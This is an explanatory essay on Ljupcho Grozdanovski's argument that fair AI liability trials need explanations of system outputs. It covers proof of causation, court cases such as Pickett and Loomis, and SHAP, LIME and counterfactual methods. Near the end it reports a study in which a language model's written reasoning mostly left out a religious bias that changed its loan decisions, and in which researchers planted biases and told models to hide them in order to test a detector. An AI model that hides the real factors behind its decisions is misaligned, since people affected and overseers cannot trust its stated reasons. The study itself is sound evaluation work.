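# Ljupcho Grozdanovski on explainable AI and the proof of causation in liability cases

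## What must someone harmed by an AI system prove?

Ljupcho Grozdanovski is a legal scholar at the University of Liège who studies what the parties to a lawsuit must prove and how they obtain the evidence to prove it. In recent years he has applied these questions to harm done with AI systems. One example in his main text on the subject, *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024), is a person who applies for a loan at a bank that uses an AI system to pre-approve applications. Suppose the bank rejects the application, and the applicant suspects that the system disfavours people of their race.

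The applicant cannot see which other people the bank approved and does not know how the bank usually assesses credit. Grozdanovski writes that the applicant would first need to show that the output was racially biased. That means showing that the system had linked, say, place of residence with ability to repay, and that this link was a key factor in the refusal. They would also need to show where the bias came from, which could be the data the developers used to build the system or associations the system drew on its own.

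If nobody introduced the bias, it is unclear who should pay. Grozdanovski suggested in earlier work that liability should fall on whoever accepted the risk. That could be a developer who released a system with a record of such malfunctions, or a user (here the bank) who knew what harm such systems typically do and used one anyway. This is a proposal, not current law.

### Damage, fault, defect and causation

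The applicant must prove three things. The first is damage, meaning a loss that the law compensates, such as the extra interest the applicant paid to a more expensive lender. The second is a ground for holding the defendant liable, and the third is causation, a link between that ground and the damage.

What a claimant must prove depends on the type of liability. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) describe the main types in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant caused the damage intentionally or negligently. To prove negligence, the claimant must identify the standard of care that applied and show that the defendant fell short of it. For example, a bank that never checked its system for bias might be negligent.

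Under product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective, roughly, if it lacks the safety the public can fairly expect. Under strict liability in the narrower sense, a person who uses a dangerous thing for their own purposes is liable if the danger materialises, and the claimant only has to prove that it did.

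The loan applicant would probably have to rely on fault or on discrimination law, since EU product liability covers physical injury, damaged property and lost data, but not refused loans. Proving fault would still not be enough, because the bank may have tested its system carelessly but refused this applicant for insufficient income.

### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

The claimant generally bears the burden of proof, and loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided about fault, defect or causation. Legislators sometimes ease this burden. In EU discrimination law, a claimant who establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination shifts the burden to the defendant, who must then prove that there was none. This is of limited help to the loan applicant, because most of the facts that would support the presumption are in the bank's files.

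Legal systems also differ on how sure the court must be. English civil courts treat a fact as established if it is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to be convinced that the allegation is true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained this standard in 1970, in the case of a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, a daughter of the last Tsar. The judge needs a degree of certainty that is usable in practical life and that silences doubt without wholly excluding it.

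If the evidence persuades a judge that there is a 60% chance that bias caused the refusal, the applicant has proved causation in London but not, under the formal rule, in Frankfurt. Comparative lawyers disagree about how differently judges in the two countries decide cases in practice, so the real difference may be smaller than the formal rules suggest.

### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test to decide causation. Under this test, the conduct complained of is not a cause if the harm would have happened without it.

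The court must imagine what would have happened under different circumstances, and someone has to specify what to remove from the actual ones. If the AI system had not been used at all, a loan officer might have refused the application too. The court could instead remove only the bias and ask what the same system would have produced if it had not linked residence with repayment. Grozdanovski cites the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who describe courts asking whether compliance with the law would have averted the harm. Under that test, a court would compare the actual bank with one whose system was unbiased, which it can hardly do without some idea of how the bias affected the applicant's score.

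The test also gives the wrong answer in a well-known situation. Two people separately start fires, the fires reach a house at the same moment, and each alone would have burnt it down. Removing either fire alone would not have saved the house, so under the test neither fire caused the loss.

Grozdanovski takes this example from another philosopher of law, Michael Moore, along with a variant in which one fire destroys the building before the other reaches it. The earlier fire plainly did the damage, but under a strict application of the test it also doesn't count as a cause, because the later fire would have destroyed the building anyway. American courts often avoid this problem by asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

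Something similar could easily happen with the loan if the applicant's income was also below a cut-off that the bank applies to everyone. The biased score and the low income would each have been enough for a rejection, so the bank could truthfully say that the bias made no difference. The but-for question, as Grozdanovski words it, gives the wrong answer when there are two sufficient causes because it only checks whether a cause was necessary for the harm, although he describes the test as a way for courts to examine sufficiency too.

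### Why opacity makes proof hard

All of this assumes that someone can find out what the system did. Lawyers and engineers call a system opaque when people cannot. One reason is secrecy, because the bank or its supplier has the records and the applicant does not. A court can deal with that by ordering disclosure of evidence.

The other reason remains after disclosure. In machine learning, developers fit a mathematical model with many parameters to a large body of data instead of writing out the rules that the system follows. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that even the system's creators, who have access to the code, the training data and the trained parameters, may find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision.

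Machine-learning models create further obstacles for claimants. They pick up statistical associations, which need not correspond to causes, and tiny changes in the input can change the output abruptly. If a system keeps learning after its sale, a claimant will also struggle to show that a defect was already there when the product left the provider. However, Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect safety regulators to forbid this kind of learning where it could cause physical harm.

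Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how far an expert would get in the best case, in which the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs. They wrote three sets of hypothetical accidents, involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in a school. The technology is close to what companies have built or piloted, and the victims are third parties with no contract to rely on.

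In the cleaning-robot case, a colourful pushchair stands in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern while the baby's guardian looks at a shop window. A street-cleaning robot drives into the pushchair, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby. The robot's vision system may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner. Or vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse it, or an attacker may have jammed the sensors or broken into the control units.

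Even if the vision system was to blame, there are several possible stories behind the failure:

- A software update, meant to cut false alarms, raised the level of confidence that the system needed before it treated something as an obstacle.
- The provider was slow to send out a fix for a known flaw, or the operator was slow to install it.
- The employee who was supposed to supervise the fleet remotely did not do so properly.

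Depending on which account of the harm is true, the liable party could be the robot's producer, a supplier of one AI component, the city or its contractor, or the attacker.

The expert could check the robot's list of detected objects, if the robot keeps one, and find the pushchair missing. She could rule out jamming if the raw sensor data look correct. She could then suppose that the missed detection is connected with the robot's decision to keep moving forward. This may be enough for prima facie evidence, which supports the claim unless the other side answers it.

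But she has found only a correlation, which does not exclude other explanations. The pushchair's brake may have been off, so that it rolled suddenly towards the robot. The defendant might also show that the same robot would have behaved correctly in slightly different light. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to trace the collision back to any particular input, and that legislators should ease the burden of proof on victims.

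They reasoned about an invented accident rather than examining a real robot. They also never say what standard of proof the expert has to meet, which could affect the outcome. An English judge could find for the family without ruling out the runaway pushchair, as long as the missed detection was more likely than not the cause, but a German judge would require stronger proof.

How much an expert can learn about an accident also depends on the machine's design. In the drone case, an expert with readable records from each component could reconstruct the crash. If a single model instead turned the drone's raw sensor data directly into rotor commands, she would have no intermediate steps to read.

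Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency in Tort Law*, argues that opacity is a smaller problem than the number of people who contribute to the harm, which spreads causation thinly among them. In Kim's view, the relationship between a model's input and its output is known, objective and deterministic. The pushchair case partly supports this argument, since several of the possible causes are things that people did or failed to do, and an expert could look for some of them in ordinary maintenance records. The argument fits the loan case less well, because an applicant who knows that the same application always produces the same refusal still does not know whether race affected the decision.

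### Grozdanovski's two kinds of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and design practices meant to let people understand how an AI system works or why it gave a particular output. Grozdanovski classifies explanations by when they are given and what they explain.

Grozdanovski uses "ad hoc explanation" to mean an account of the standards that developers followed when they designed and documented the system, before any harm occurred. For the loan system, it would cover how they chose and cleaned the training data and how they tested for bias. A post hoc explanation comes after the event and covers how the system reached the disputed output, in this case the refusal of the applicant's loan. "Ad hoc" normally means improvised for a particular occasion, and other writers would call the first kind of explanation "a priori", a term Grozdanovski also uses. He calls the two kinds together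 "full" explainability.

Grozdanovski came to AI from the law of evidence. In 2015 he defended a doctorate on presumptions in EU law. He coordinates JUST-AI, a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence that studies procedural fairness and judicial redress in AI litigation. Its *Governance Board* page lists him as a Research Associate of the FNRS, Belgium's national fund for scientific research, in the law department at Liège.

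Grozdanovski's work on the subject began with discriminatory hiring algorithms, including Amazon's, in *In Search for Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). Vida (2021), in *In Search of Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination*, a report on a seminar Grozdanovski gave that year, summarises his argument that EU law was ineffective for claimants and unfair to respondents, and that the remedy was to remove algorithmic opacity and rethink the notion of human agency. According to the University of Liège, Grozdanovski's 2021 article gave him the idea for his present research on AI and evidence. His 2024 article moves from discrimination to liability for AI-related harm in general. He returned to discrimination in a 2026 workshop paper, *Evidence of algorithmic discrimination*.

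Ljupcho Grozdanovski argues in a 2024 article that a fair trial over AI-related harm requires full explainability, because the parties cannot properly debate causation unless they can learn how the system reached the harmful output. Grozdanovski also argues that the two liability directives the European Commission proposed in 2022 mainly support ad hoc explanations, which help show whether a defendant complied with technical standards but not how the system caused harm.

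## Why does Grozdanovski say that proving causation requires an explanation of the output?

Grozdanovski does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes down to five claims:

1. When an AI system is involved in harm, the law assumes that a human is responsible, without finding out what the system did.
2. A causal explanation succeeds in court if it fits the facts and the person who receives it finds it believable.
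3. A trial is fair only if the parties can take a real part in it, which includes understanding the evidence and giving evidence themselves.
4. In a dispute over an AI system, taking a real part means understanding how the system reached its output and why somebody relied on it.
5. The parties therefore need full explainability, both ad hoc and post hoc.

He supports the fourth claim with court cases, mostly from North America, and most of the argument's weight rests on it.

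### The refuge of ignorance

In his *Ethics*, the 17th-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza describes a stone that falls from a roof and kills a passer-by. Some people insist that God willed it. If you answer that the wind blew the stone down, they ask why the wind blew just then and why the man was walking there. They keep asking until you appeal to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the refuge of ignorance".

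Grozdanovski thinks lawyers now treat human agency in much the same way. They assume a programmer or user caused the harm because people have always believed that people harm people, not because anyone traced this harm back to a person. He accepts that the assumption is reassuring and that it did little damage while investigations reliably led back to a human anyway. He worries about cases where harm occurs but there is no evidence that a human contributed to the output, such as when a loan system picks up a racial bias on its own.

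This assumption is a background belief about how harm comes about. He sometimes calls it a presumption, but it isn't one in the technical sense, because no particular fact has to be proved first to trigger it.

The complaint conflates who caused the harm with who should pay for it. A legislator can make a bank pay for its system's errors without believing that a banker caused them. An employer often pays for an employee's wrongdoing without proof that the employer caused anything, and Grozdanovski compares an AI system to the employee in such a case. He also proposes holding liable the person who accepted the risk, which does not show that this person caused the output. The complaint is stronger against fault-based liability, because a court that knows nothing about how the system behaved may only be guessing whether carelessness led to the damage.

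### What makes an explanation good enough

Grozdanovski holds explanations to a lower standard than scientific knowledge. They must correspond to facts that a court can check. They must also convince someone, and what convinces people depends partly on what they already believe. He points out that a flat-earther will dismiss photographs of the Earth taken from space. He therefore treats believability as the practical measure of a good explanation.

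Grozdanovski borrows from Michael Ridley, who writes on explainable AI, the idea that people ask why one thing happened instead of another and pick out one or two causes from many. The rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank said no instead of yes, and has little use for a full account of the model's arithmetic. Grozdanovski also draws on the evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who argue that courts compare the two sides' explanations rather than put a numerical probability on each fact. On that view, the applicant needs to show that bias explains the refusal better than the low income the bank cites.

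Believability alone doesn't establish the need for post hoc explanations. A judge might find it believable that a well-reviewed system worked properly this time too. A neat but false account of what a model did could also be more persuasive than a true and complicated one. Grozdanovski recognises this danger and says that explanations need an anchor in reality, so the case for post hoc explanation has to rest on the demand for facts.

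### What a party must be able to do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten basic capabilities. In 2018, the legal scholar Abenaa Owusu-Bempah produced a similar list for trials, which Grozdanovski uses as his guide.

According to the list, a defendant should be able to understand the charge, the evidence, the trial process, and the consequences of conviction. They should be able to instruct a lawyer, decide how to plead and whether to give evidence, and make any other decisions the trial requires. They should also be able to follow the proceedings and give evidence. The tenth item is any other ability that the court considers relevant.

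This list is for people accused of crimes. A loan applicant who sues a bank faces no charge and enters no plea, although they do need to follow the proceedings and give evidence. More importantly, the second ability is to understand the evidence *adduced*, meaning evidence a party has already put before the court. Grozdanovski needs a stronger right, to obtain evidence that nobody has produced yet and that an expert might have to create. Only the open-ended tenth item could cover that.

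The principle of equality of arms supports Grozdanovski's argument better. It is part of the right to a fair trial in EU law and applies in civil cases too. He reads it as requiring, among other things, that both sides have access to the information that supports their claims, though he notes that the EU's Court of Justice allows exceptions.

### From proof to reputation

Grozdanovski wants to start from what litigants need, and he looks for this in decided court cases. He finds that when courts cannot get proof of how a system behaved in the case before them, they rely instead on how well it performs in general. He calls this a move from *probatio* (proof) to *fama* (reputation), and his first example is a murder prosecution in New Jersey.

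In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor to analyze that way. The prosecution sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, which had built a program called TrueAllele to analyze small or mixed samples. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares the hypothesis that a particular person contributed to the sample with the hypothesis that an unrelated person did. It identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

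Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code so their expert could look for errors. Grozdanovski reports that the code has about 170,000 lines and that experts estimated a full review would take eight and a half years, so reverse-engineering was not an option. In his account, the courts then turned to what experts say about TrueAllele in general. He lists testimony from the company's expert, validation studies and publications, and rulings from other states.

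In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, gave the defence access to the code. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the source code of such software is entitled to it, and that Pickett had shown one. The judges wrote that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access." The defence would also get records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. A protective order would guard the company's trade secrets by restricting who may see the material and what they may do with it.

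The estimate of eight and a half years came from Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, designed TrueAllele and testified for the prosecution. He made it while arguing against disclosure, and assumed that someone would read ten lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year, taking 17,000 hours in all. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, so the task could be done. Two specialists in software testing, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court what reviews of those programs had found. The one used in New York contained a hidden function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the other had at least thirteen coding faults.

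New Jersey's Attorney General argued that the defence did not need the code, relying on the general evidence that Grozdanovski lists. The trial judge had accepted a similar argument in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (2020). He refused the defence's request because others had tested and validated TrueAllele, and because the prosecution would let the expert view the code at its office and take notes. The appeal judges reversed that decision, which had relied on the program's reputation in place of proof. According to *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* in Criminal Legal News, they also criticised courts elsewhere for relying on an observation in one earlier ruling without examining it, and called the result a "house of cards".

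Grozdanovski's discussion of the case does not mention that the defence won access to the code. He calls the demand for it legitimate, but he takes the case as a sign that the best evidence may be out of reach. He also gives the eight-and-a-half-year estimate without the outcome in his slides for a November 2023 talk. After the defence won access, the case went back to the trial court, as Forensic Magazine reported in *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. It is unclear whether a defence expert reviewed the code or, if so, what they found.

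The outcome weakens his description of what courts do and supports his view of what they should do, since the judges linked access to the source code with a fair trial. But that access is not a post hoc explanation. The Appellate Division wanted the defence to be able to check whether TrueAllele correctly carries out the method its designers describe, which is a question about the program in general. Much of what it ordered, such as the design documents and test records, would count as ad hoc explanation under Grozdanovski's definition. The judges did not require anyone to explain how the program arrived at its result for Pickett.

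### The sentence that would have been the same

His claim about reputation fits *State v. Loomis* better. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in that case concerned COMPAS, a program that compares offenders with people who have similar records and estimates how likely each offender is to reoffend. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge had a report that included his COMPAS scores.

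As Grozdanovski recounts, Loomis argued that nobody could verify the scores unless he could see how the program weighed its factors. He also objected that the sentence was not individual to him and that the program took account of gender. The Supreme Court looked at outside studies instead. Some states, including New York, had tested COMPAS and found it generally accurate, but Loomis cited a 2007 Californian study that found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending. The court concluded that the judge had used the scores only as an aid and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

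Grozdanovski objects that general studies are weak proof of accuracy in a specific case. He writes that people harmed by a self-driving car need to know why this one turned right instead of left, not statistics about that make of car. He is right that a tool can be accurate on average and wrong about Loomis. Still, a good record is some reason to expect a correct output. Under the English standard of proof, that record could settle the matter unless the other side raised something specific to the case, which a post hoc explanation might help them do. Grozdanovski also finds a use for general evidence, because a system's good record can justify a person's decision to rely on it even if the output turns out to be wrong.

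The finding about the sentence is a bigger problem for Grozdanovski. The Wisconsin court applied a version of the but-for test by asking what the judge would have done without the program at all. The court didn't need to know anything about how COMPAS works to answer that. So where a human makes the final decision, a court can sometimes settle causation without an explanation of the output.

Grozdanovski calls this reasoning peculiar and says it allows for speculation. The criticism is fair, since a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what they would have decided without it. But explaining the score would not remove that doubt, because the explanation would not show what the judge would have done.

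### Finding the person behind the program

*United States v. Coscia*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2017, was about intent. A trader had used a high-frequency trading program for spoofing, placing orders and then withdrawing them once the market had moved in the direction he wanted. Spoofing is a crime only if someone intends it, and a program has no intentions. In Grozdanovski's account, the programmers settled the question of intent by revealing in their testimony that the trader had commissioned a program capable of spoofing. He concludes that courts may keep asking for evidence until they find a responsible human.

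This is a good example of the fact-finding he wants, and it led to a human without anyone having to assume that one was responsible. But it gives little support to the claim that post hoc explanation is needed. The program did what the trader had ordered, so its output was not puzzling. The decisive evidence was about instructions the trader gave before the program placed any orders, which makes it closer to an ad hoc explanation.

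### Do criminal cases tell us anything about compensation?

Pickett, Loomis and Coscia were all defendants in criminal cases, where nobody was claiming compensation. In the first two, the state used a program's output as information against a person, and the court had to decide whether that was fair. In the loan case, the output itself did the harm. A right to challenge information that someone uses against you does not obviously include a right to investigate an event that harmed you.

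The Appellate Division also relied on grounds that a civil claimant lacks. It pointed out that Pickett's liberty was at stake, that the constitution guaranteed him a chance to present a complete defence, and that New Jersey gives criminal defendants broad access to evidence before trial. Someone suing a bank for the extra cost of a loan would need other grounds.

But the claimant may need the explanation more. The prosecution may lose a piece of its evidence if nobody can show that TrueAllele is reliable, but the applicant may lose the whole case if nobody can work out what the bank's system did, because the applicant has the burden of proof.

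Grozdanovski also discusses *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, which is closer to an ordinary liability claim. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. People it had flagged sued over the accusations and the penalties that followed. They complained that the determinations were wrong and that the agency should not have relied on them. These complaints match the two things Grozdanovski says litigants want to understand.

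Yet he reports that the court required no post hoc explanation and seems to have taken the harm itself as proof that the output was inaccurate. That makes sense if a person can show from their own records that they committed no fraud. MiDAS also followed fixed logic trees, so there was much less to explain than in a system that learns from data.

The court found the harm "fairly traceable" to two companies involved with the system. Grozdanovski treats this as a test for who should pay, but American federal courts use the phrase when deciding whether a plaintiff may bring a case. That standard is easier to meet than the but-for test, so the ruling does not settle what the plaintiffs would have had to prove about causation to win damages.

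In his 2023 slides, Grozdanovski sums up the case law with the line "Victims always request post hoc explanations". But Pickett and Loomis were not victims of an accident, and Loomis lost his case. The cases are evidence that people want explanations of outputs, but litigants ask for whatever might help them, so their requests do not show that a trial is unfair without an explanation. To show that litigants are entitled to explanations, Grozdanovski has to return to his third claim and the principle of equality of arms.

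### Asking people which evidence convinces them

Grozdanovski acknowledges that the case law is at an early stage and that the trend he sees has not yet consolidated. He has since set up two research projects to gather a different kind of evidence.

JUST-AI's *PROXAI* describes a global consultation that Grozdanovski leads with Christophe Dubois. They plan to ask which documents, witnesses and expert reports respondents consider most relevant to a fair trial over AI-related harm, and how much each proves. The researchers will sort the answers into a taxonomy of evidence and use it to propose procedural abilities for litigants. They will also compare fair-trial safeguards in several national systems, EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

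The other, which JUST-AI describes in *KNOW.THY.AI*, is a 48-month project with at least 140 expert respondents, who will be legal practitioners, courts and AI programmers from the EU, the Council of Europe and five countries (Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy). The researchers will use analysis of variance, a statistical method that tests whether the average ratings of different groups differ by more than the spread within each group would predict. They also plan to build an open-access language-processing tool for auditing how much information is available about an AI system in future disputes. JUST-AI's descriptions of the two projects give no results, and the one for KNOW.THY.AI, last updated in December 2024, still lists both doctoral posts as unfilled.

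If the 140 people were spread evenly over two organisations and five countries, each would have 20, or about seven from each profession. That is a small number for detecting differences between, say, German and French judges. The ratings will also measure what professionals find convincing, which is again believability, and a court cannot learn from a survey whether a convincing explanation is true.

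In his 2024 article, Grozdanovski wonders whether victims shouldn't be the ones to decide what they need to know, but the planned respondents for KNOW.THY.AI are lawyers, courts and programmers.

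## Can explainability methods produce evidence that a court can rely on?

An explanation can convince everyone in the courtroom and still be wrong about the model, so a lot depends on how the expert produced it. Take an invented bank whose system scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × repayment history − 0.4 × postcode flag

Income and repayment history run from 0 to 1. The flag is 1 for people who live in certain districts and 0 for everyone else. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.60. An applicant with an income of 0.9, a repayment history of 0.8 and a flag of 1 scores 0.45 + 0.24 − 0.40 = 0.29, so the bank refuses the loan. Without the flag, the same person would score 0.69 and be approved.

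The formula shows this directly, so nobody needs a special technique to discover it. A small decision tree is just as readable. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flag is 1 or whether income is below 0.7. Each path through them ends in a decision, so an expert only has to follow the applicant's path.

Grozdanovski relies here on a 2020 review by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who add that decision trees cope poorly with new cases, which makes them less attractive to businesses. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, illustrate how much accuracy a readable model can lose. They tested several models on 6,517 loan applications. Their one readable model, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), rejected 570 people who went on to repay. Their best model, which combines five others, rejected 40 such people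 and also missed fewer defaults. A different readable model might narrow that gap.

### How the post hoc techniques work

When nobody can interpret a model directly, experts mostly change its inputs and see how its output changes. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that the resulting explanation remains separate from the model itself.

**Feature relevance** methods give each input a number for its contribution to the output. The best known is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It measures how much adding an input changes the score, averaged over the possible combinations of other inputs. To represent a missing input, it fills in values from a comparison group of other applicants. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average.

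**Local approximation** replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly on cases close to the one in dispute. With a method called LIME, an expert generates thousands of altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. The expert then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. Studies of credit scoring mostly use LIME and SHAP, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

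**Counterfactual explanation** looks for a change that would have turned the refusal into an approval. For the invented applicant, removing the flag is the only single change that works. Nobody with the flag can score above 0.40, however rich and reliable they are. More complicated models usually allow several counterfactuals, and whoever supplies the explanation can choose which to give. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a lender telling a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The lender doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she were a man.

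**Explanation by example** points to similar cases. An expert might find that the bank approved another applicant who had the same income and repayment history but no flag. Courts make comparisons like this in discrimination cases. But two real applicants usually differ in other ways, and any of those differences could explain why the bank approved only one of them.

### When an approximation reverses the answer

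Citing a textbook by Uday Kamath and John Liu, Grozdanovski concedes that post hoc methods are "not 100% faithful to the original" model. They also often leave out detail needed to understand how the model makes its predictions. He still thinks that post hoc explanations can "perhaps" give the most convincing understanding of causation in AI liability cases.

How much a loss of fidelity matters depends on where it occurs. Suppose the bank's model is far more complicated than the formula, but gives this applicant the same two scores, 0.29 with the flag and 0.69 without it. An expert fits a local approximation, which gives the flag a weight of only 0.10 because the flag matters less for most of the altered copies. The approximation reproduces the applicant's actual score of 0.29 exactly, but it predicts 0.39 without the flag, which is still a refusal. A court that trusted the approximation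 would wrongly find that the flag did not change the outcome.

A correctly calculated SHAP value can also mislead a court. For a weighted sum like the bank's formula, the flag's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's flag value and the group's average. If half the comparison group has the flag, the contribution is −0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.20. Someone who adds 0.20 back to 0.29 gets 0.49 and wrongly concludes that the bank would have refused anyway. The error arises because the SHAP value compares the applicant with the average member of a group, while the but-for test compares the applicant with the same person without the flag.

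An expert who has the model can avoid both problems by setting the flag to 0 and running the model again. This is harder with a robot's camera image, where it is unclear what to remove. The test can also miss bias if other inputs, such as the applicant's school, carry the same information as the postcode.

### Three causal questions

A successful rerun shows that the flag changed the output. To win compensation, the applicant has to answer three questions about causation:

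1. Did this input change the output?
2. Did the output change what happened to the claimant?
3. Did someone's breach of duty cause the system to behave this way?

Explainability methods can show what changed the system's output, but not whether the applicant would have been refused anyway. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose income it cannot verify, and this applicant never sent any payslips. The flag turned an approval into a refusal inside the system, but a loan officer would also have refused this applicant at a score of 0.69. The applicant's claim for the extra cost of another loan then fails the but-for test. The useful evidence here is the bank's lending policy and how its staff treated other people without payslips. The same kind of question decided *Loomis*, where the court asked what the judge would have done without the program.

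Grozdanovski proposes a test for whether a person relied on an output automatically. He asks first whether the output was the determining factor in the decision, and second whether the person would have decided the same way without the system. If both answers are yes, he would call the decision automated. But a yes to the second question suggests that the output did not cause the decision, because an output that made no difference is not a but-for cause.

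Proving that a breach caused the system's behaviour requires another comparison, between the model the bank used and the one it would have used without the breach. Say the developer carelessly skipped a test that would have exposed the effect of the flag. A careful developer might have removed the flag, but then the bank would have approved more people, and it might have raised its cut-off to keep its lending steady. At a cut-off of 0.70, the applicant with 0.69 would still be refused. Or the developer might have trained a new model that picked up the same pattern from other inputs. An explanation of the existing model cannot show which model the bank would otherwise have used. Design records and the developers' testimony are better evidence of that, and much of this evidence is what Grozdanovski calls ad hoc explanation.

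Grozdanovski wants the law to let litigants discover what role the system played, how far humans were involved in the output, and who should pay. Post hoc techniques mainly help establish the system's role. His claim that these techniques give the most convincing understanding of causation is therefore too broad if it covers the whole chain from breach to damage.

### What recent experiments found

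Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much explanations change when someone records an input more coarsely. Patel trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept it fixed. For 120 people, the study compared explanations based on exact age with explanations based on the midpoint of an age band, using six ways of drawing the bands. It also repeated the explanations with nothing changed, to measure how much they vary by chance.

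The model's decision changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same decision while age's SHAP contribution shifted by more than 95% of the shifts that came from repetition alone. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next, and in four of the six cases its shift was no bigger than this variation between runs.

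SHAP was not simply malfunctioning, because the model received different ages. Although the ranking of the inputs by importance barely changed, a ranking is not enough for the but-for test. The invented applicant was 0.31 short of approval, so a court needs to know whether the flag lowered the score by at least that much, not just whether it was the most important input.

The choice of method also affects the explanation. Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP and LIME to their best credit model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but showed no statistically significant agreement on the order. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Some of the disagreement may come from the samples, which contained 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME.

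They also found that SHAP ranked an applicant's record of past defaults sixteenth out of seventeen inputs, even though past defaults plainly matter to lenders. The lender's own credit grade, which ranked second, already reflected them. As they put it, "Attribution to a feature is not attribution to a cause." Similarly, a faithful explanation of the invented bank's model would identify the postcode flag but not race, even if race was the reason those districts got the flag.

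Pratama and Tseng then had a small language model turn the numbers into a short text, as a bank might do for its customers. They checked one case closely, an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000. The text gave the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture as causes of the risk, although according to the numbers all three lowered it. It left out the size of the loan, which was by far the biggest factor. One case cannot show how often this happens, and larger models may do better. An automatic comparison of the text with the numbers would have caught the mistake.

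Some systems use a language model to make the decision, and the model writes out its reasoning as it does so. A court might treat that text as evidence of the model's real reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the factors that change a decision appear in such reasoning. They gave seven language models hiring, university admission and loan decisions, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each attribute, they made two versions of an application that differed only in that attribute, and looked for cases where the decision changed.

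Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. For one application, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model and instructed it either to hide them or to state them openly. The method classified 92.5% of 80 test cases correctly. It detected 85% of the hidden biases and never classified an openly stated bias as hidden. The researchers filtered out many altered applications that changed more than the intended attribute, but some may have remained.

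The experiment undermines a model's stated reasoning as evidence, but it supports changing one thing and running the model again. However, an average gap of 3.7 points does not show which applications were affected. A claimant would have to rerun their own application many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

### Would an American court admit the evidence?

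American judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted to use a lie detector test based on blood pressure. The court rejected it because a scientific method had to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. Some state courts still apply this rule.

The Supreme Court set a more flexible test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), where parents blamed a drug for their children's birth defects. Judges consider whether experts can test the method and have done so, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether the field generally accepts it. General acceptance counts in a method's favour but is no longer essential. The list comes from the Court's interpretation of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as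 *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) correctly notes, though Grozdanovski attributes it to the rule itself.

Rerunning a model with one input changed does well on testing, because the other side's expert can repeat it and check the result. Experts can also test an approximation by comparing its predictions with the model's. Peer review is no great obstacle for SHAP and LIME as general methods, since researchers have published a great deal about both. But reviewers will not have seen the settings an expert chose for a particular case, and Patel's results suggest that such choices matter. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) adds that trade secrets can restrict outside review of commercial AI tools.

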